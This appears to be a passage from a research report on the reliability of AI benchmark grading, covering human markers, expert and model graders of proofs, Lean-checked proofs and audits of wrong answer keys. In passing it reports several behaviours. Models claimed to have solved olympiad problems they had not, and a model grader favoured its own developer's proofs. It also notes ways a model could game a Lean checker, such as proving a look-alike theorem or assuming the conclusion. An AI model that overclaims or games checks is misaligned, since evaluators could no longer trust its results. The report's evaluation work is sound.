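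The evidence that ordinary training causes this is much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that gave the rewards did not receive the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When the researchers corrected these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

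They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human participants. Wen's results are still good evidence that people short of time accept persuasive wrong answers, because that finding doesn't depend on how the model learned to write them.

Later studies support the general point but do not repeat either experiment. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators favoured dense answers with many references, even when the references were not credible, and missed factual errors. The study is descriptive and has no controlled comparison.

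In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as suggestions from an AI system and planted errors in some of them. People caught 82% of digit slips and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that violated the definitions shown on every screen. Each person saw just ten tables, so some of the difference may come from particular tables.

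### Why people miss errors

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people the same news comments under different labels, chosen at random for each person. Comments with faulty logic averaged 3.35 out of 5 for logical accuracy when labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written and 2.40 with no label. The labels made little difference to the ratings of sound comments. The experiment tested judgments of logic, not facts, but it suggests that a marker who knows which answers come from human experts will forgive more of their mistakes.

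Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. This extra work made them more lenient. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy did not fall. A marking form that asks for a reason only when an answer is marked wrong could have the same effect. A bonus of 75p for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors, though the researchers could only observe attitudes, not assign them.

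These experiments contain little direct evidence that rushed marking is careless. Wen and colleagues set time limits but did not compare shorter and longer ones. *JudgmentBench* asked lawyers to spend at most 20 minutes on each evaluation and let them skim documents of more than 100 pages, but it also had no slower group for comparison. In Beck's experiment, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. Slower participants did better once the analysis adjusted for other differences between people, but this may be because they were more conscientious. A proper test would assign time limits at random.

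The evidence on expertise is also indirect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people recruited online check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time at first and 82.7% in a later round, when the same pool had more practice. Some of the gain may have come from better raters staying on. Hosking's researchers found far more errors than the crowd workers did, but besides knowing more, they may also have taken more time.

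Model graders are more lenient without a reference answer, and people plausibly are too, but none of these experiments isolates that effect in people. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians grade answers against a reference answer and follow a sensible rule of marking an answer incorrect if it is too vague to judge. However, the study has no group of physicians who graded without the reference.

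The order in which people grade answers can affect the scores even when the graders aren't tired. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 people scored five items in varying orders. The two weakest items scored lower when they came later, while the best item scored somewhat higher. Five items are too few to tire anyone, so the likely reason is that people avoid extreme scores until they have seen the range. Testers can reduce this effect by showing graders sample answers first and shuffling the order.

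### Ways to make marking more reliable

Blind marking hides the author's identity and any earlier mark. Nahar's results support hiding the author's identity. Nagl's support hiding the first mark, since he reports that second markers tend to give a grade close to one they have already seen, which makes agreement between the two marks weaker evidence that either is right.

A standard formula gives the gain from averaging independent marks. If one marker has a reliability of r, the average of k markers has

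reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The American law professors' r was 0.58. Adding a second marker would bring the largest gain, raising it to 0.73. Three markers would reach 0.81, and seventeen would reach 0.96, which is also what the 1968 study found.

As with panels of models, averaging raters' verdicts doesn't remove the mistakes they share. In the Gemini experiment, taking the majority verdict of five or six raters increased accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five raters who were each right 75.1% of the time made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. An automatic fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, so even a majority of ordinary human raters was a less accurate standard. The verdicts counted as correct came from more carefully chosen human raters.

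Showing raters sources can make them more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped raters when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Once the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the verdict with its reasoning and confidence lowered their accuracy.

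Accuracy was highest when the fact-checker decided the sentences it was confident about and people decided the rest by majority. It was 89.3%, or 91.3% if the people also saw the quotations. Some of that gain may be due to practice, because the group that saw the quotations worked later.

Planted wrong answers measure how carefully people are grading only if they resemble real mistakes. An obviously misplaced reply can catch graders who aren't reading, but not those who read without checking the facts. Hosking and colleagues mixed in replies to other questions, and crowd workers rated these lower than the genuine reply more than 97% of the time. Yet crowd workers recruited in the same way missed most of the factual errors in the main experiment.

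Exam boards use a stronger version of this check, mixing in scripts with known scores to find markers who have become stricter or more lenient. A benchmark could do the same with errors taken from real chatbot replies, but it would need many of them. Even if a marker rejects all 20 planted errors, the Wilson interval for the false-accept rate extends to 16%.

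## Expert marking of proofs and reasoning

Marking only final answers is much easier than checking every step of a proof, but it can reward bad reasoning. Suppose a question asks for the largest number C for which a + b is at least C × √(ab) whenever a and b are positive. A chatbot can try a = b = 1, find that C can be at most 2, and answer 2. The answer is right, but the chatbot has checked only one pair of numbers and hasn't shown that C = 2 works for every other pair.

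### Right answers without sound steps

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Its benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 test problems written by medal-level International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) competitors. About half require finding the best constant, as above, and the rest require choosing the relation between two expressions from six options.

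The researchers gave the problems to 29 models and told them to reason rigorously. One model grader checked the final answer, and four others each looked for one flaw: generalising from a few examples, skipping a step that needs justification, rounding where exact values matter, or miscalculating. A solution counted as fully correct only if it passed all five graders.

| Model | Final answer right | Final answer right and steps sound |
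|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

Guessing among the six options can't explain Grok 3 mini's result, because the model did slightly better on the problems without options. The most common flaw across all the models was a skipped step, which the graders found in 85% of solutions.

The step graders' mistakes probably explain little of the drop. Judging by their published error rates, each grader passes 97% or 98% of sound solutions, so a sound solution would pass all four about 90% of the time. But the size of the drop depends on how much justification a marker demands, and a mathematician might accept some of the skipped steps. It also depends on how much the model is allowed to write, since o3's share of fully correct solutions rose from 21% to about 31% when the limit was raised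 above the standard 10,000 tokens.

### Proof or Bluff

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts mark whole proofs. They used the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's best school mathematicians, and began testing that March, within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted every problem four times. Four markers with olympiad experience took three problems each, so two people independently marked every proof. Each problem was worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42.

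The USAMO publishes no official marking scheme, so the team wrote one for each problem. Problem 1 asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd number n, all the digits of n^k in base 2n are greater than a given number d. The scheme gives 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, 2 for the bound and 1 for finishing correctly. Markers could give points for valid approaches that the scheme didn't cover.

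Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or fewer out of 42, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6. Yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and the notable exceptions were two attempts by o3.

The top four models had some advantages over the rest. Three of them came out after the problems were public, and the markers graded all four later than the others and without full anonymity. Their lead was still large, and most of it came from the two easiest problems.

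Petrov and colleagues then gave the proofs to three model graders, along with the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer. The table shows the average totals for seven of the models.

| Author of the proofs | Experts | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
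| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

The experts gave o1-pro 1.2 points, while o3-mini gave it 19.3 and Claude 3.7 gave it 21.0. Ordinary differences between human markers are much too small to explain this. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts mark 48 solutions to the same six problems, with errors planted in them. These two experts gave identical marks only 58% of the time, but they differed by an average of 0.62 points per solution. Even if every difference went the same way, the total over six problems would change by less than 4 points.

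The lenient graders also hid most of the difference between good and bad models. The experts scored the top four models 8.5 points higher on average than the other seven. That gap shrank to 1.9 points when o3-mini graded and to 3.7 points when Claude 3.7 did. o3-mini gave its highest total to QwQ, perhaps because QwQ's simpler attempts were easier to follow.

o4-mini's marks were closer to the experts', but they favoured models from OpenAI, its own developer. Petrov and colleagues report that it gave OpenAI's proofs 41.3% more points, after comparing its marks with the experts'. Their published totals suggest an even larger difference. o4-mini gave OpenAI's four models 8.5 points too many on average and the other seven 2.8 too many, a gap of about 60% of its average total.

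The cause may be writing style rather than bias toward a grader's own developer. The markers noted that o1-pro and o3-mini wrote clearly, and Claude 3.7 also overmarked OpenAI's proofs more than it did the other proofs. Either way, a tester who relied on o4-mini's marks would have ranked o1-pro far too high.

The low scores are out of date. According to *RefGrader*, a study of automatic proof grading, models went on to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. In July 2026 the news agency AFP reported that two AI systems, from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had received full marks at that year's IMO. The three model graders are just as dated, so judging whether models can now mark proofs requires later experiments.

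### Automatic proof grading since 2025

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested what a proof grader needs. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 145 competition problems and 435 proofs written by three models. Five experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. Six model graders then marked a set of these proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how many points too high or too low the marks from five of these graders were on average.

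| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

A reference solution helped with grading proofs less than a marking scheme did, although a reference answer removes most of the difficulty of grading short answers. A valid proof may look nothing like the reference, and the reference doesn't show how many points to deduct for a gap. Adding the reference to the marking scheme made all six graders more generous.

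Part of the marking scheme's advantage comes from the experts having used the same schemes, so a grader that follows the scheme will agree with them more closely even if it finds no more errors in the proofs. With both documents, the marks o3 set too high and too low nearly cancelled out on average, but its mark for a typical proof still differed from the experts' by 0.96 points.

Ma and colleagues also used their best grader, which combines several runs, to pick the best of 16 proofs of each problem. Its choices averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 4.62 for the experts' choices and 2.48 for a simple right-or-wrong grader's. Their grader was therefore good enough to select proofs, although its individual marks were often a point off.

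Assigning partial credit is a separate difficulty from finding errors. In *RefGrader*, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flagged incorrect proofs but misjudged how many points they deserved. The grader agreed more closely with human markers when it first derived a rubric from reference solutions.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in marks for 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems. In one answer, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x, which equals sin 2x, with 2 sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "Major Error" but still gave 11 points out of 14, because the later steps followed from the wrong formula. The expert gave 2. In another answer, a student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before declaring that it followed a pattern, and later left a term out of a sum. The model pointed out both faults and gave 10 points, twice the expert's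 mark.

The researchers chose these extreme cases from the largest disagreements. Some teachers would also give marks for correct work that follows an early mistake. But the human markers agreed on what the rubric required. When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, the two marks were identical 82% of the time and never differed by 2 points or more. Gemini 3 Pro was at least 2 points off on 29% of the students' answers, and GPT-5.2 on 41%. Asking Gemini to verify its work before scoring made its marking worse.

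Gemini's grades were off by at least 2 points on only 13% of model-written answers to the same problems. That figure is more relevant to testing chatbots, but a grader that works well on chatbots' answers may still fail in a classroom.

Model graders are also lenient in university mathematics. In Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues' *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts marked more than 1,300 proofs written by models, and seven model graders marked the same proofs using rubrics. The graders accepted between 38% (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 75% (Llama 4 Maverick) of the proofs that the experts failed. Some of these proofs had only a few subtle gaps, but serious enough ones for an expert to fail them.

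DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72% came closest to the experts' 68%, mainly because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It accepted 40% of the bad proofs and rejected 12% of the good ones, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

A stricter rubric didn't bring GPT-5.2 Pro's marks closer to the experts'. This is consistent with the ProofBench result, because both conditions included a rubric and the experts had used the more lenient one. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that graders barely favoured proofs from their own model family, so o4-mini's bias in 2025 may not be typical of newer graders.

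Model graders do better when they have a reference solution and only have to decide whether an olympiad proof passes. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested three cheap open models on 1,000 proofs that experts had marked, counting 6 or 7 points as a pass. The published figures imply that a majority vote of the three accepted 91% of the good proofs and about 16% of the bad ones. Requiring all three to accept a proof cut the share of bad proofs accepted to about 7%, but it also cut the share of good ones to 78%.

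Even under the stricter rule, human markers had failed about one in seven of the proofs that the models passed. The rule suits a tester who would rather fail a good proof than pass a bad one. Paying for a stronger grader had no clear benefit. On a sample of 200 proofs, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdicts 85% of the time over four runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well but cost roughly a hundred times as much.

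### First Proof and "minor revisions"

Research problems are harder to mark because they have no established marking scheme, and few people know each subject well enough to judge a proof. The First Proof project began in February 2026 with ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Its organisers did not grade the answers, and in *First Proof* (2026) they warned against treating the list as a benchmark.

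*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the project's second round, which ended in June and was designed as a proper benchmark. Four AI systems produced 39 proofs for ten new problems. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that 30 expert referees marked the proofs as a journal would, with two or three referees for each, and did not know which system had written a proof. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) lists the four possible ratings: essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, requiring major revisions, or rejected.

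A proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions, a standard many journals use. Under it, a flaw is acceptable if it is small and the author could probably repair it easily. This is more lenient than the olympiad rule, which gives full marks only to a complete proof, but it fits how mathematicians treat one another's papers. Referees can disagree about whether a repair would be easy, so Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro's as four or five.

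According to Harvard FAS, referees gave the "minor revisions" rating both for mathematical errors and for inadequate citations. A complete proof that fails to credit earlier work can therefore get the same rating as a well-referenced proof with a small gap. Measuring how often the mathematics was right requires the referees' reasons as well as their ratings.

The winning system, ProofCouncil, was built around the same ChatGPT model and could consult other companies' models. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system cost about $350 per problem, compared with about $12 for ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone. On the nine problems the paper analyses, ProofCouncil solved six and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four. With so few problems, that difference could easily be luck. ProofCouncil also submitted nothing for one problem because of repeated technical failures, so it lost a chance at another point for reasons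 unrelated to its mathematical ability.

Expert marking at this level is slow and unpleasant. The referees met at Harvard for two days of intensive reviewing, whereas journals often take half a year or more to review a proof. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading AI-generated solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task". The referees may have missed errors because of the short schedule, but nobody has published a comparison with slower reviews of the same proofs.

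The third round, in October, penalized systems for wasting the referees' time. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), wrong proofs could receive negative marks, while blank submissions and openly partial results scored zero for correctness. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale as −1 to 1, with a pass at 0.5. A wrong proof scored −1 therefore receives the same penalty as a wrong answer in AA-Omniscience's index.

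One system, Siege, submitted proofs for only five of the ten problems, and three of them passed. Under the June rules, submitting all ten could not have hurt its score. Because the problems and the scoring both changed, the October results don't cleanly measure progress since June.

Other researchers can reuse the problems, but without the referees they usually use weaker marking. The developers of Ansatz, another AI system, ran it on the October problems and had a language model compare its results with the published answers. They acknowledge in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that this was not a review of the proofs, so Ansatz's results aren't comparable with the refereed ones.

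The referees' reports can also be used to test model graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds such a test from the June proofs, keeping only those on which the referees agreed. This makes the reference marks more reliable, but it removes the borderline proofs, which are probably the hardest to grade.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A computer can check the steps of a proof if it is written in a formal language. In Lean, the best-known such language for new mathematics, definitions, theorems and proofs are all computer code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules. Confident writing doesn't affect the result, and the kernel rejects a proof with a missing step, however obvious that step may seem.

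FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 open conjectures on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, uses Lean for all its marking. Adamczewski and Bloom give the model each conjecture as a Lean statement, and the model must prove or disprove it. Nobody needs to know the answer in advance, and marking another model requires no new referees.

A model could still try to cheat by proving a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, redefining one of its terms to make it trivial, or adding the conclusion as an assumption. A program called Comparator guards against this by checking that the theorem and all the definitions it depends on are identical to those in the trusted version. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms, then rechecks the whole proof with the kernel, where the model can't interfere. The tester doesn't have to trust the model, but still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the software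 that isolates them.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A statement that overlooks this may be much easier to prove than the original problem, or false for an irrelevant reason. Lean would still accept a correct proof of it.

People therefore have to compare the statement with the original question. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 statements came from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation.

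In an earlier project, an AI system attempted 353 formal statements based on Erdős's problems and settled nine of them. All the proofs were valid, but it would have been wrong to count nine solved problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those as unambiguously solved. In some cases the system had settled only a part or a variant of the problem. In another, part of the question depended on what Erdős meant by "density". The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under a second, and the question remains open under a third.

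Formal checking also produces false rejects, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. This is especially likely if the argument relies on known results that Lean's mathematical library doesn't contain, since the model then has to prove those too. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. Some research questions can't be included in the benchmark because the library lacks the definitions needed to state them.

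Lean's standard is also stricter than a journal's. A human referee can accept a proof with a small gap, but Lean rejects it until the gap is closed. Showing that a conjecture would settle a famous open problem earns no credit, though mathematicians might accept that as a conclusive result about the conjecture. Lean checks only correctness, so an expert must still judge whether a proof is original, credits earlier work or contains an important idea.

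## Audits of answer keys

When a test marks a chatbot against an answer key, a mistake in the key becomes a mistake in the score. Suppose a share e of the reference answers is wrong. A perfect chatbot answers those questions correctly and loses the point each time, so it scores 1 − e. For a chatbot with a true accuracy of a, which happens to match the wrong keys a share w of the time,

score = (1 − e) × a + e × w

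The wrong keys therefore lower the model's score by e × (a − w). The loss is largest for the strongest models, which are usually right and so seldom match a wrong key. A lenient grader raises scores, especially those of weak models, because they give more wrong answers that it might accept. The table compares the two effects on four-option questions, assuming that wrong answers and wrong keys are spread evenly over the options.

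| True accuracy | Score if 10% of keys are wrong | Score if the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 32.5% |
| 60% | 55.3% | 64% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 95.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

With the faulty key, about two thirds of the answers marked wrong for the 95% model are right, so a tester who studied the model's failures would mostly be studying errors in the key.

A model can gain marks from a wrong answer key if it makes the same mistake as the question's writer or has memorised the published answer. If e is the share of questions whose keyed answer is wrong, a score above 1 − e is a sign that this has happened, provided the tester has a good estimate of e.

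### How many keys are wrong

Estimates of e can be far too low. The website ValueTheMarkets gives earlier estimates of 7% to 10% for FrontierMath in *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. According to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review then flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 out of 350, or 42%. The share was similar in the main set (128 of 300) and among the hardest problems (19 of 50).

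A perfect model might have scored above 58% on the old version, because a model can still give the expected answer to a badly worded question. The 147 problems may include unclear questions as well as wrong answers, but Epoch AI's list of changes gives only the totals.

Several audits of Humanity's Last Exam have reported different error rates, partly because they count different things. In July 2025 researchers at FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, reported that published research contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that they checked 321 questions using one of their own systems and independent experts. The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. One question asks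 for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gives oganesson. Physicists have made only five atoms of oganesson, and FutureHouse pointed out that theory predicts it is a solid rather than a gas.

The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They had recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, then revised the benchmark and repeated the exercise with another 200. Organisers, question writers and auditors discussed each apparent error until they agreed. The organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

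The organisers are right that single reviewers sometimes missed an old paper or a basic concept that supported the answer key. But their procedure gave the question's writer a say in whether the question was wrong, which probably lowers the error rate they reported. They also defend answers that come from a contributor's hands-on research and are hard to find in the literature. Such answers may be right, but other people cannot easily check them, which is a serious drawback in an answer key.

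In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones. The researchers revised 1,143 questions and classed the other 689 as uncertain.

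Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so fewer than 1,143 keys were mistaken. The researchers publish results for the text-only questions whose wording or answer they changed. Comparing the gains on those questions with the gains on the full set implies that about 26% of the text-only questions were changed in this way.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
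|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The revisions raised every score by 8 to 12 points but didn't reorder the seven models in the published results, apart from breaking a tie for fourth place. The two best models gained the least, although on the arithmetic alone we would expect strong models to gain the most. They had already matched about a fifth of the original keys on the changed questions, more than twice DeepSeek's share. Some edits may only have tidied the wording of questions whose answers were already right. The strongest models may also have memorised some of the original answers, which have been public since 2025.

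### Separating bad keys from bad questions and bad graders

An audit must distinguish wrong answer keys from unclear questions and grading errors, because each needs a different fix. Stanford AI Lab's example of a grading error is a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00".

Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, had all of these faults. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had a mathematician read every problem twice for *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. They edited 647 problems (14.6%), but this was an audit of the questions, so that figure is not the rate of wrong answer keys. They also labelled 247 problems as unsuitable for ordinary marking, most of which asked for a proof or an estimate or depended on a missing picture.

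For 28 of the 61 problems that had lost a picture, GPT-5 sensibly pointed out that information was missing, but one of the two model graders marked all 28 replies wrong. Another problem was to find the smallest positive integer that appears nowhere in the problems of a 2023 contest. Nobody could work that out without the contest papers, but GPT-5 gave the expected answer, possibly from memory.

Ballon and colleagues then compared Omni-Judge, which the benchmark's makers had trained to grade answers, with GPT-5 mini on the 4,181 remaining problems. The graders disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that flaws in the benchmark caused 14, including 11 caused by wrong or incomplete reference answers. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. Replacing it with GPT-5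 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place.

One of the 11 problems is to find all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs. GPT-5 gave a formula that covers infinitely many, including (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini marked this answer incorrect because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but for the wrong reasons.

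If the sample is typical, about 37 of the 338 disagreements involve a bad reference answer, or just under 1% of the problems. The true share is probably higher, because the mathematicians didn't look at answers on which both graders agreed, and two graders that use the same wrong key will usually agree.

### How the errors got in

Some errors in answer keys are copying mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports questions whose original source gives B as the answer while MMLU gives C. Poor records of how students collected the questions make such errors hard to trace. Gema's team checked 5,700 questions by hand and found errors in 57% of those they analysed in virology. Medical answers that were copied correctly can also go out of date.

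Other errors come from the question's writer. One computer science question in Humanity's Last Exam is about speeding up a language model by having a "draft" model propose text that a "target" model accepts or rejects. It asks how often the target accepts the draft's proposals if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because the software may use different routines for the two models' calculations and get slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, the theoretical rate.

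Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could miss such mistakes because they did not have to verify each solution in full. They mainly checked that questions followed the guidelines. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions and tested each submission on leading models before anyone reviewed it. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met these requirements. The organisers later offered rewards for reports of errors.

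Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of wrong keys, because a model that answers one of those questions correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a question, and 50 of the questions have wrong keys. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions and never match a wrong key, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, the share rises to 51%. The problem therefore grows as models improve, unless someone checks the answers to the remaining questions.

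Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects they show. In earlier work, two other research groups had people relabel its 50,000 test images, so Guo could count how many wrong labels passed each filter. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The share rose to 28% among the images that one older image-recognition program got wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 programs in the main group got wrong. The strictest filter therefore kept about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

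The exact percentages for photographs don't apply to exam questions. The effect can also be avoided. ImageNet-A, a published set of images that a program had failed, has about 10% wrong labels, no more than ImageNet as a whole. People had picked out clear images after the filtering, and the program chose from only 200 categories instead of 1,000, which weakens the effect.

The revised Humanity's Last Exam fits the same pattern. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 got 52% on the changed questions and about 40% on the others. The changed questions were apparently easier, and may have passed the filter only because their keys or wording were faulty. This evidence is weaker than Guo's because models helped to check the answers and suggest repairs, which could have made the new keys closer to the answers models tend to give.

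### Finding wrong keys by model agreement

Checking every key by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors look for questions on which many models give the same answer and the key has a different one. If models made unrelated mistakes, a dozen of them would almost never choose the same wrong option.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports the results. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. One of these questions is about Americans buying an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both net exports and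 GDP fall, but the models correctly answered that only net exports fall, since GDP counts goods produced in the country.

Unanimous disagreement is therefore strong evidence of a wrong key on MMLU, but it misses most of the wrong keys. Gema's hand check had already corrected 85 keys among these questions, and all 12 models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them. The test misses an error if even one model matches the wrong key, from memory or by mistake.

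If unanimity catches 40% of all wrong keys, as it did with the 85, then the 63 it caught imply a total of roughly 157, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number may be higher, because the mistakes people notice most easily are probably also the ones models agree on.

Agreement among models is less reliable on harder questions, where they are more likely to share a misconception. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different developers unanimously contradicted the key on 6 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. The paper attributes four of these cases to shared habits of reasoning. In one, all four models counted 2,500 revolutions where the key has 3,536, because they made the same assumption about acceleration. In another, they gave an energy per mole where the key gives it per gram, though the fault could equally lie in the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found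 confident wrong answers shared by models from different companies, though on only 46 questions.

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) compared three models' answers on MMStar, a test with questions about images. When the key marked two models wrong, they had picked the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. Errors in the key must account for some of this agreement, because an incorrect key marks two models wrong when both pick the right option. The researchers therefore treat the 134 questions on which the models unanimously contradicted the key as candidates for human review. An early version of their software filled in missing answers from the key, which hid about 90% of these conflicts.

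Human review removes many false alarms. For *MMGist* (2026), another test with images, researchers flagged 5,477 of 8,831 questions using several warning signs, including failure by all 12 models. Further checks by models and then by people confirmed that 1,569 were faulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. It found two wrong keys, while the other questions were hard, needed an image or referred to another question. Automatic signals can also miss most errors. Those in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) found between two and four of nine known faults in a sample of MMLU.

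### Correcting only the disputed questions

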